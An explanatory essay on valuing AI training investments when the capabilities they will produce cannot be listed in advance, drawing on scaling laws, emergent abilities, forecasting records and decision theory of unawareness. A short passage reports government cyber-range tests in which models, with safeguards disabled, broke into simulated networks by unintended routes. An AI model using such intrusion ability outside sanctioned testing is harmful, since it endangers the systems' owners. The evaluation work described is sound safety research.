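# Investment decisions when payoffs are expected but their specific form is unknown

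## Why a buyer can know the total value and not its parts

A company that trains a large AI model pays for the training before anyone knows what the finished model will be able to do. The company may have good reason to expect the model to earn more than it costs, but it usually cannot list the new capabilities that will bring in the money. A capability is something a model can do reliably enough to be useful, such as writing working software. Form uncertainty means not knowing which capabilities an investment will produce, even when the buyer can estimate their total value.

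A training run is also an irreversible investment, meaning that the buyer cannot recover all the money if the run disappoints, because the electricity and chip time have already been used. Developers now make such commitments on a very large scale. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the document the company filed before selling shares to the public. That figure covers all of the company's computing, not one training run. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers have made no matching promise and can leave at any time.

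Several bodies of theory apply to a purchase like this. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to invest later in a real asset or project. Economists who study real options try to measure option value, the extra worth of keeping a choice open until the buyer knows more. Other economists study general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that spread across many industries, keep improving, and prompt their users to invent more. Decision theorists study unawareness, which means lacking the concept of a possibility rather than thinking it unlikely. Not knowing the parts matters for safety as well as profit, because some of the capabilities that nobody can list may be dangerous. Much of the work of protecting against a dangerous capability requires knowing what it is, whereas an investor can profit from the total value without knowing its parts.

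### What a scaling law predicts

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Most of the cost of building one has traditionally gone into pretraining, in which the model receives text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the actual next token gets a higher probability in similar contexts. Compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates it at about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text needs roughly 1.2 × 10^20 operations.

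The model's score is its loss, or average prediction error: take the probability the model gave to each token that in fact came next, take minus the logarithm of it, and average over a large body of text that the model did not train on. Lower is better. A scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts this average error from the model's size, data and training compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form as

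L(C) = L₀ + A × C^(−α)

where C stands for size, data or compute, L₀ is a floor that the loss approaches but does not cross, and A and α are positive numbers that researchers fit to the runs they have already done.

The exponent α tends to be small. Kaplan and colleagues left the floor out of their fits and found that, with plenty of data, doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. Their exponent for compute was 0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. These gains are modest for the money, but they were very regular, and some trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

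A buyer can use that regularity. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company fitted a curve to training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the full run began, the company used the curve to predict the final loss, and the prediction was very close. Such a fit is a local empirical model, since the slope can change between training regimes. The approach has still held up well. *Universal scaling law* (2026) cites studies that found scaling laws across different data mixtures, model architectures and training algorithms, and others that extended them to some task scores.

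However, customers pay for a model's usefulness, which depends on loss in a much less regular way. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models that reach the same loss on the same mix of training data have similar abilities, even when their sizes differ. But the relationship between loss and ability varies greatly from task to task, and on some tasks ability does not even rise steadily as loss falls. So a developer can work out quite precisely how much it will cost to reach a given loss, but knows much less about what the resulting model will be able to do.

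### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) bases an argument about investment on this gap. Loss falls predictably with scale, and lower loss goes with better average performance across many tasks. A developer can therefore estimate a model's cost beforehand, and can also estimate the return if some valuable output improves smoothly as loss falls. In the paper's words, scaling laws "de-risk" the investment. A search company does not need to know which queries a better model will help with, because its revenue comes from all of them together.

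Researchers tested the method on film recommendations by asking language models of increasing size to predict how viewers would rate films. The typical error fell smoothly from 1.06 for the smallest model to 0.94 for the largest, compared with 0.82 for the best specialised system. By extending this trend, they estimated that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to match that system. A buyer could therefore decide against the language model without knowing which films the models misjudged.

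Single abilities improved more abruptly. On three-digit addition, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time, the version with 13 billion was right 8% of the time, and the version with 175 billion was right 80% of the time. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that the largest model did better at three-digit subtraction, scoring 94.2%, a difference that seems hard to predict from a loss curve. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar jump on a multiple-choice test of knowledge, where guessing earns 25%. Every version under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the version with 280 billion scored 60%. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a season. Any one task is a very small part of what a model does, and performance on it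 can change sharply while overall performance changes smoothly.

The addition figures are weaker evidence of a sudden jump than they appear to be. OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so a gradual climb within that range would have produced the same scores. The choice of scoring rule can also exaggerate a jump, though *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that forecasting particular tasks remains a challenge even with careful scoring. Whether or not the jump was sudden, a buyer who had seen only the scores up to 13 billion parameters had no good reason to predict 80% for the next model.

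Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, compared the laboratory's position to "buying a mystery box". The laboratory has good reason to expect valuable new capabilities, but it can make few confident predictions about what they will be or what preparations it will need to release them responsibly. Some capabilities remain unknown even after the model is trained. Researchers appear to have discovered only after training that GPT-3 could do few-shot learning, which means picking up a new task from a handful of examples within one interaction. They found its capacity for chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model does better by writing out its steps, several months after the public had begun using it. Ganguli and colleagues found an unwelcome ability because they tested for it. They asked language models to predict whether criminal defendants would offend again,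 a use they oppose, and the largest model was right 63% of the time, against 66% for a purpose-built risk score.

Both papers describe old models. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports 98.5% to 100% on simple addition for three openly available models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, all smaller than the GPT-3 version that scored 8%. The tests are not identical, but it is fairly clear that one recipe from 2020 reached reliable addition at 175 billion parameters and other recipes did so with far fewer. Post-training has further weakened the link between compute and ability. Recent studies cited in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found large differences between models with similar compute, because post-training often brings out abilities that pretraining had left latent.

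The contrast between the average and its parts has held up better than the figures. But the buyer's confidence in the total has always rested on the scaling law together with the record of earlier models, each of which turned out to be worth more than the last, and the assumption that lower loss will keep leading to things people will pay for.

### A hundred applications

A total can be nearly certain even when its parts are not. Suppose a planned model has a hundred possible applications, each with a 10% chance of working. An application is worth $1 billion if it works and nothing if it doesn't, so the expected total is $10 billion.

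One application's payoff, measured in billions of dollars, has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the applications succeed or fail independently, the variances add up to 9, and the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance between the result and its mean) is $3 billion. The total then comes to at least $5 billion about 98% of the time, so $5 billion is a very good price. The buyer still has almost no idea which applications will make up that total, because there are some 17 trillion equally likely ways to pick ten applications out of a hundred.

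The predictability of the total depends heavily on the applications being independent. If every pair of applications has a correlation of just 0.1, the variance becomes 9 × (1 + 99 × 0.1) = 98.1, and the standard deviation rises to about $9.9 billion, almost as much as the mean. Such a correlation arises, for example, if a single coin toss decides whether all the applications have a 19.5% chance of working or all have a 0.5% chance. The expected total is then either $19.5 billion or $0.5 billion, depending on the toss. Adding more applications hardly helps, because at this correlation the standard deviation never falls below about 95% of the mean.

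The values of a single model's applications are surely correlated, because the applications share the model and many share customers and competitors. A scaling law reduces the shared uncertainty about whether the training run will reach the loss its developer planned for, but not about whether a rival will offer the same thing at half the price. The buyer can know the total value only as well as it understands these shared factors.

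An investor can therefore pool gains, at least to the extent that they are independent, but a developer mostly can't pool defences, because each has to fit a particular danger. If there are a hundred possible dangers instead of a hundred applications, each with a 10% chance of appearing, the developer should expect ten to appear. If it can't tell which ones will appear and pays for defences against ten, it should expect to have covered only one of those that do. A filter that blocks instructions for growing a pathogen does not stop a model from breaking into computer networks. Some protection against losses can be pooled. A compensation fund pools losses in much the way an investor pools gains, because the same money can go to any victim.

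### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The buyer in the example knew every possible application and the probability of each. *Investing in the Unknown and Unknowable* (Zeckhauser, 2010) distinguishes three states of knowledge an investor can be in, and uses the word "risk" only for this one.

Under uncertainty, a term Zeckhauser credits to the economist Frank Knight's 1921 work, the investor knows what could happen but not how likely it is. The developer still has its hundred applications but cannot tell whether each has a 2% or a 30% chance, so the expected total could be anything from $2 billion to $30 billion.

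Under ignorance, the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. When OpenAI trained GPT-3, chain-of-thought reasoning seems to have been missing from the list rather than listed with low odds. Zeckhauser held that nobody can sensibly assign probabilities to unidentified outcomes, although decision theorists have built formal models of incomplete lists.

Zeckhauser nonetheless expected high returns from investing in ignorance. Most people stay away from such investments, which keeps prices low, and those who go in often bring a skill that raises the value of what they buy. The essay's opening case is the economist David Ricardo, who bought British government bonds four days before the Battle of Waterloo. Ricardo could not calculate the odds of the battle, but knew that the seller was eager and that few others were bidding. (This looks more like uncertainty than ignorance, since Ricardo knew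 perfectly well that Napoleon might win or lose.)

The developer loses little if its list omits an application, since it can start selling that application once somebody finds it. Omitting a danger is more serious, because nobody can build a defence specific to it, and the harm may far exceed what the developer spent and may fall on people who had no part in the purchase.

### Kinds of preparation

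Advance preparation is protective work funded before a dangerous capability appears. It is specific if it helps against only one named capability, as the pathogen filter does. It is general if it speeds or strengthens the response to whichever capability appears, such as a rehearsed procedure for taking a model out of service within the hour. A reactive response is protective work that begins only after somebody has observed the capability. It wastes nothing on dangers that never arrive, and the people doing it know what they face, but it comes too late to prevent harm done in the meantime.

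Willingness to pay, the most a decision maker could spend on a measure without being worse off in expectation, puts specific and general preparation on one scale. Suppose each of the hundred dangers has a 10% chance of appearing and would do $1 billion of harm if it did. The expected harm is then $100 million from each danger and $10 billion from all of them. Specific preparation that removes all the harm from one danger is worth at most $100 million, while general preparation that removes only 5% of the harm from each is worth up to $500 million. This result depends on the dangers being equally likely and equally bad. If one known danger accounted for half of the expected harm, a complete defence against it would be worth $5 billion, ten times as much as the general measure.

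## What can and cannot be forecast about new AI capabilities

A forecast about future AI models can be about how much they will improve overall, when they will gain a particular ability, or which abilities they will gain. In 2019, a forecaster could have correctly predicted that language models would improve a great deal, been wrong by years about when one would pass a bar exam, and had no idea that models would reason better by writing out their steps. Form uncertainty is uncertainty about which abilities models will gain. It is the hardest of the three to measure because a forecaster has to name an ability before anyone can score a prediction about it.

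### The dispute over sudden abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argued that such abilities could not be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models' scores alone. They collected dozens of examples, in which scores typically stayed near chance while training compute grew many times over, then rose well above chance.

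The size at which an ability appeared depended heavily on how the developer had built the model. GPT-3 began to do three-digit arithmetic at 13 billion parameters, but Google's LaMDA did not until 68 billion. Specialists also misjudged what larger models could do. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test in which the model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design or its training objective was the cause, and proposed trying a different design. Google's PaLM later beat guessing without that redesign, at 540 billion parameters.

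Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps in ability came from how the models were scored. They claimed that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities" (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025). One such metric is exact-match scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly right answer.

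Suppose a task has ten steps and a model earns credit only if it gets all ten right. If its chance of getting a step right is the same each time and independent of the other steps, a model that gets 80% of steps right completes 0.8^10, or about 11%, of the tasks. At 95% per step it completes about 60%, so a 15-point improvement per step raises task completion by about 49 points.

The forecast depends on which score is used. Suppose each task has ten steps that must all be right, and successive models get 60%, 70% and 80% of steps right. They will complete about 0.6%, 2.8% and 10.7% of the tasks. A forecaster who sees only the task scores and adds the latest gain again will predict about 19% for the next model. One who does the same with the step scores will predict 90% per step, and therefore 35% on the task. But small errors in the step forecast become large errors in the task forecast.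 If the forecaster expects 92% per step and the model reaches 95%, the task forecast will be 43% and the result 60%.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection that the scoring method caused the jumps. On six of their tasks they also measured loss, and found that it was already improving among small models whose scores had not moved. They doubted that scoring explained all the jumps, because some occurred on classification tasks, which have no chain of steps to get wrong. They also could not use loss to predict the model size at which scores would start to rise.

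*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on multiple-choice questions. It replaced right-or-wrong marking with the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, and with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth. Lower Brier scores are better, and giving four options equal probability scores 0.75. On both measures, performance still improved sharply only after pretraining loss fell below a certain level. This would help forecasters if the level were the same for every model, since they predict loss best, but they would still need at least one model past that level to locate it.

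Chance may matter too. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models trained on addition with different random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that set a run's starting point. On sums longer than those in training, the results fell into two clusters, even on a continuous score. If large models behave like this, even a perfect forecaster could give only a probability that a particular run will produce the ability. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes on several continuous measures at once. So better scoring explains many of the jumps, but probably not all.

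### Predicting a task score from smaller models

Researchers have since tried to forecast task scores in two stages. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a set of small models using about 1% of the compute of the models they wanted to predict. They fitted one curve to predict a model's loss on a task's correct answers from its size and amount of training data, and another to predict accuracy from that loss. On four multiple-choice tasks, their forecasts for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters were within 2 percentage points of the actual accuracy. On four other tasks, the average error was 6.9 points.

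In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

All of these methods start from an existing test. With the right test, a developer can predict fairly well how a model will do on school science questions, but it cannot use a curve to foresee an ability that it has no questions to test.

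### How fast the whole frontier moves

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures overall progress by the length of the tasks that models can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to models. A model's horizon is the estimated time that people take to do tasks the model completes half the time. By March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. It had doubled every seven months since 2019, though METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024.

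Extending these trends by twenty months, to November 2026, gives a horizon of about 7 hours at the slower rate and 32 hours at the faster one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The faster trend was much closer to this result, though the comparison is rough because METR had added longer and harder tasks in the meantime.

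The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

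The trend may also cover only some kinds of tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers automatically in those fields, which suits reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Some of METR's newer tasks call for judgement, and models did worse on those. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

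Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from METR's trend with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier than a test, and the gap may also partly reflect which tasks the companies counted. Still, time horizon forecasts seem to apply mainly to well-specified tasks, and a buyer who uses them to predict usefulness may be disappointed.

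### A cyber trend that kept changing

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the same method to breaking into computer systems, and counts a task as within reach when a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

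AISI had checked whether any single model was driving the February result by leaving models out one at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check can't detect later changes in the trend, however. The test was also running out of tasks difficult enough to challenge new models. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even under a tight limit on how much text it could process.

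Such revisions can greatly change when work on a defence must start. Suppose a dangerous ability requires a horizon sixteen times as long as today's (four doublings), and a defence takes 18 months to build. If the doubling time is 8 months, the ability is 32 months away and the defender can wait 14 months before starting. If it is 4.7 months, the ability is about 19 months away and the defender has to start almost at once. AISI cautions that its evidence cannot show when AI will reach any particular threshold, so even the 19-month estimate deserves little trust.

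AISI also runs cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models in the title broke into AISI's hardest range in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. A range is an all-or-nothing task with many steps, so a moderate gain on each step could explain much of the jump. However, AISI had planted no route into this network, and the models found routes that its designers had not intended. The designers were testing for network attacks but did not know which ones they would see.

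In March 2026, the leading AI models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test whose puzzle environments come without instructions, though people could solve every environment (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to results that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The March scores gave forecasters very little to extrapolate from. The date on which a model counts as having an ability also depends on the software around it, since the adapted setup raised Astra's score by almost 30 points.

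### How forecasters have done

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. Superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

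| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
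| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open mathematics problem of Millennium Prize rank | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | An apparent solution in September 2026, which still lacked formal validation in late October |

Todd gives two reasons for the slow forecasts. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a rate between the old one and the new one. Todd had also read benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big as a rise from 10% to 20%.

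Some forecasts underestimated AI progress, but others were accurate. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Short-range forecasts of familiar tests have also been fairly accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The largest error in that survey was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 points too low.

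Forecasters can also change their minds abruptly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, largely because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate still led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), to revise their forecasts of when a company would rather keep its AI researchers than its human ones. The most bullish of them had given even odds that this would happen before 2029, and all of them now think it likely in 2027.

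### Wrong about speed and wrong about kind

Nearly all of these misses concern speed. People had named FrontierMath, break-ins to computer networks and the great unsolved problems of mathematics long before AI succeeded at them, but were wrong about when it would. This pattern arises partly because a forecasting record contains only questions that somebody thought to ask. The State of AI Report, an annual review that makes about ten specific predictions a year, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 graded forecasts. Readers can't tell from that record how many important developments were missing from the list.

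Examples of failing to forecast what kind of capability will appear have to come from other evidence. Chain-of-thought reasoning is one, since people used GPT-3 for months before anyone discovered it. The unplanned routes into AISI's network are a smaller example, because everyone had foreseen that general kind of danger. Forecasters can also misjudge which abilities come together. Todd had thought that solving hard problems with known answers might be a long way from having new ideas in mathematics, but the gap turned out to be small. Conversely, anyone who expected AI systems that are good at programming to also be good at designing evaluations would so far have been wrong.

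A developer that has misjudged only how fast AI capabilities will advance still knows what to build, so it can make specific preparations, though they may be late. It can start sooner, spend more each month, or tie the work to a test score instead of a calendar date, as long as scores on that test can still rise. If it has misjudged what kind of capabilities will emerge, starting earlier on the same defences won't help. It needs general preparation, such as open-ended testing after training. A company defending its network needs both specific and general preparation. It knows that break-ins are coming and can tighten its security now, but it can't list the routes an attacker will find, so it also needs to be able to detect and repair breaches it didn't plan for.

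## Putting probabilities on possibilities nobody can name

The standard way to value a risky choice is to work out its expected utility. The decision maker lists everything that might happen, gives each item a probability p, and decides how good the choice would be in that case (its utility, u). The value of the choice is then

EU = p₁ × u₁ + p₂ × u₂ + … + pₙ × uₙ

Economists call the items on the list states. In the usual version of the theory, which Leonard Savage published in 1954, exactly one state must occur and the decision maker must know all of them before choosing, as Svetlova and van Elst (2014) explain in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics*. The probabilities of the listed states add up to 1, so a missing state gets no probability and the calculation ignores whatever would happen in it. New evidence can't add the missing state, because Bayes's rule, the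 standard method of updating, only removes listed states that contradict the evidence and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion.

Replacing single probabilities with ranges, such as 45% to 55% for heads on an untested coin, doesn't help either, because a decision maker can't attach a range to a state they have never thought of.

### When a new possibility joins the list

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) proposed a rule for assigning probability to a newly discovered possibility. The decision maker reduces the probabilities of all the old possibilities by the same proportion to make room for the new one, so their relative odds stay the same.

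Suppose a developer thinks customers for its next model will mostly want help with programming (60%), tutoring (30%) or translation (10%). It then realises they might mostly want companionship, and gives this a probability of 20%. The old probabilities each shrink by a fifth, to 48%, 24% and 8%, so programming is still twice as likely as tutoring.

Karni and Vierø build the list of states from the available actions and their possible results. A state specifies the result of every action, so two actions with two possible results give 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third result raises the number to 3² = 9, including the original four. Columbus could plan for sinking, turning back or reaching India, but not for finding a continent he had never heard of. Discovering a third action instead gives 2³ = 8 states, because each old state splits in two. The rule then applies to the odds between the pairs.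 People can also discover a link between a familiar action and a familiar result. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, unaware that the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water.

The main argument for the rule starts from the assumption that if two actions have the same result in every newly discovered state, the discovery gives no reason to change one's mind about which is better. Karni and Vierø also assume that a discovery leaves people's attitudes to familiar risks unchanged. They prove that, for someone who otherwise maximises expected utility, these two assumptions are equivalent to keeping the old odds fixed.

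The rule keeps the old odds fixed, but it does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get, which was 20% in the example. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not determine anyone's starting probabilities either. This is a fair defence of the theory, but an investor may still need the number. Suppose a programming product costs $5 billion to build, and earns $10 billion if customers mostly want programming help and nothing otherwise. It is worth building if the chance of that demand is 60%, which makes expected earnings $6 billion, but not if the chance is 48%, which makes them $4.8 billion. The decision changes once companionship gets more than a sixth of the probability.

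### Discoveries that change the old odds

Sometimes the old odds should change, because becoming aware of one possibility can be evidence about others. In *Dynamic Awareness*, Halpern and Piermont (2020) imagine an observer who feels sure they understand a situation, sees someone act strangely, and concludes that the person is irrational. If the observer then becomes aware of a fact they had never considered, it seems more likely that the person had a good reason.

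The same can happen with AI capabilities. Before anyone knew about chain-of-thought reasoning, a forecaster might have thought language models were ten times as likely to become good at translation as at mathematics. Finding out that models do better when they write out their steps should have raised the probability for mathematics much more than for translation. Reverse Bayesianism would have kept the ratio at ten to one.

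Piermont (2021) defends a weaker rule in *Unforeseen Evidence*. The decision maker first spreads the old probabilities over the longer list of possibilities, then uses Bayes's rule to exclude whatever the discovery has ruled out. In Piermont's example, a patient has disease A with probability 1/2, B with probability 1/4 or C with probability 1/4. The doctor then reports that C has turned out to have two variants and that the patient's tests exclude the second. If the patient splits C's probability evenly between the variants, the new probabilities are 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for the remaining variant of C. A is still twice as likely as B, because the news ruled out no part of either, but it is now four times as likely as C instead of twice.

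This answers the objection by giving up much of the original rule. The old odds are now fixed only between possibilities that the evidence leaves fully intact. When evidence counts against part of every possibility on the old list, almost any new probabilities are allowed, except that whatever had zero probability must stay at zero. Piermont calls such a discovery a paradigm shift. Chain-of-thought reasoning was arguably close to one for people forecasting language models, since it affected what they should expect on so many tasks. Reverse Bayesianism therefore works best for fairly self-contained discoveries, such as a new use for a model that is largely unrelated to its other uses.

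### Leaving room for surprises

In the 2013 theory, the decision maker never expects to discover a new result, however often the list of possible results has turned out to be incomplete. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014; final version 2017) drops this assumption and adds one more result to the list, "none of the above", which stands for everything the decision maker has failed to think of.

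They illustrate it with two drugs for the same condition. One has been used for years. The other is new and did better in tests, but might have side effects nobody has thought of. Suppose a patient gives the old drug a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of failing, and gives the new drug a 75% chance of working, a 15% chance of failing and a 10% chance of "none of the above". If success has utility 1 and failure 0, the old drug is worth 0.70 and the new one 0.75 + 0.10u, where u is the utility of the unknown result. The patient should take the new drug unless u is below −0.5, which would make the unknown result a good deal worse than failure.

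In this theory, u reflects the patient's attitude to the unknown, such as fear or excitement, and an observer can infer it from the patient's choices. The observer can also tell from those choices that the patient expects surprises. For example, a patient might bet that the new drug is more likely to work than the old one, but still take the old one. That would be inconsistent if success and failure were the only results the patient had in mind.

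A discovery can lower or raise the probability of "none of the above". As explorers mapped the Earth, fewer regions remained to be found, whereas the discovery of DNA's structure raised questions that nobody had known to ask. The theory allows both responses, so it doesn't determine how much probability to set aside for surprises initially or after each one.

Grant and Quiggin argued in 2013 that people who have repeatedly become aware of new things should infer that there are probably more, which is a reason to set some probability aside for them. Schipper (2022) endorses this argument in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*. On this view, the late discovery of GPT-3's abilities is evidence that today's models also have abilities nobody has found. The argument is inductive, so it is only as good as the resemblance between past and future, and it doesn't determine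 how much probability to set aside. In a later model of Grant and Quiggin's, which Karni and Vierø describe, a good surprise is better than every familiar result and a bad one is worse than all of them. The decision maker sorts actions by the type of surprise they might bring, but can't say how likely a surprise is. This would be hard to apply to training an AI model, which could bring surprises of both types.

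### Counting discoveries without naming them

People can assign a probability to the next thing they find being new, even though they can't assign one to a particular thing they have never conceived of. Biologists who catch animals in an unexplored forest are in this position. Schipper shows how to put a number on the probability of finding something new, using a method that draws on the statistics of discovering species.

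The first step is to label discoveries by order of appearance. Whatever turns up first is kind 1, the next thing that differs from it is kind 2, and so on. A history then records only which draws were of the same kind, a grouping that mathematicians call a partition. After three draws there are five possible histories: all three matched, none did, or exactly one pair did (the first and second, the first and third, or the second and third). A forecaster can bet on any of these before knowing what the kinds will be.

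The next step is to assume that the partitions are exchangeable, meaning that two histories are equally likely if their groups have the same sizes. The three histories with one matching pair must therefore have the same probability. The assumption is reasonable if every draw takes place in similar circumstances, so that the order of the draws carries no information.

Schipper adds two further conditions. The chance of drawing a known kind again must depend only on how often it has appeared and on the number of draws so far. The chance of something new must depend only on the number of draws and the number of kinds already found. If the forecaster also rules out no history in advance, the probabilities have to take a particular form, which the statistician Sandy Zabell proved in 1997. After T draws that have produced k kinds,

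chance that the next draw is new = (αk + θ) / (T + θ)

chance that it is a particular kind seen n times = (n − α) / (T + θ)

where α is at least 0 and less than 1, and θ is greater than −α. A higher θ means that the forecaster expected more novelty from the start, and a higher α means that each past discovery does more to raise the expectation of another.

With α = 0.5 and θ = 1, for example, the second draw matches the first with probability 0.5/2 = 0.25, and the third is then new with probability 1.5/3 = 0.5. The probability that only the first two draws match is therefore 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The probability that only the last two match is also 0.125, because the second draw is new with probability 1.5/2 = 0.75 and the third then matches it with probability 0.5/3, or about 0.167.

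Suppose that 20 draws have produced 8 kinds, and θ = 1. If α = 0.5, the chance that the next draw is new is (4 + 1)/21, or about 24%. If α = 0, it is 1/21, or about 5%. When α = 0, the number of kinds does not affect the result, so a forecaster who had found 2 kinds in 20 draws would give the same 5%. The version with α = 0 comes from Warren Ewens's 1972 work on population genetics, and the mathematician Augustus De Morgan had proposed the case with θ = 1 in 1838. Jim Pitman developed the two-parameter version in the 1990s.

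The record helps somewhat in choosing the parameters. Before the first draw, a forecaster with α = 0.5 and θ = 1 would have expected about 8.3 kinds in 20 draws, very close to the 8 that appeared. With α = 0 and θ = 1, the expected number was only 3.6, so a 24% chance that the next draw is new looks much more credible than a 5% chance. But α = 0 and θ = 4.5 also fits well, with 8.1 kinds expected, and gives an 18% chance. The two well-fitting versions give similar chances for the next draw, but their forecasts differ more over longer periods. Over 200 draws, the expected number of kinds is about 30 under the first and 18 under the second.

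Schipper's own contribution is to show which choices correspond to these beliefs, so that an observer can work out α and θ from a person's bets. Suppose that, of three draws, only the last two matched. Someone who is neutral about risk would now pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the next draw is a new kind, and up to 12.5 cents for one that pays $1 if it matches the first draw. Then α must be 0.5 and θ must be 1. The formula also satisfies reverse Bayesianism, since finding a new kind lowers the chances of all the known kinds in the same proportion.

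### Whether AI models are repeated draws

To apply the formula to AI, suppose each major model release is a draw, and its kind is the ability that brings in the most new revenue. Programming might lead for several releases before another ability does. Exchangeability does not require the releases to be independent. Under the formula, the more often a kind has appeared, the more likely it is to recur, which fits developers who keep training for whatever sold last time.

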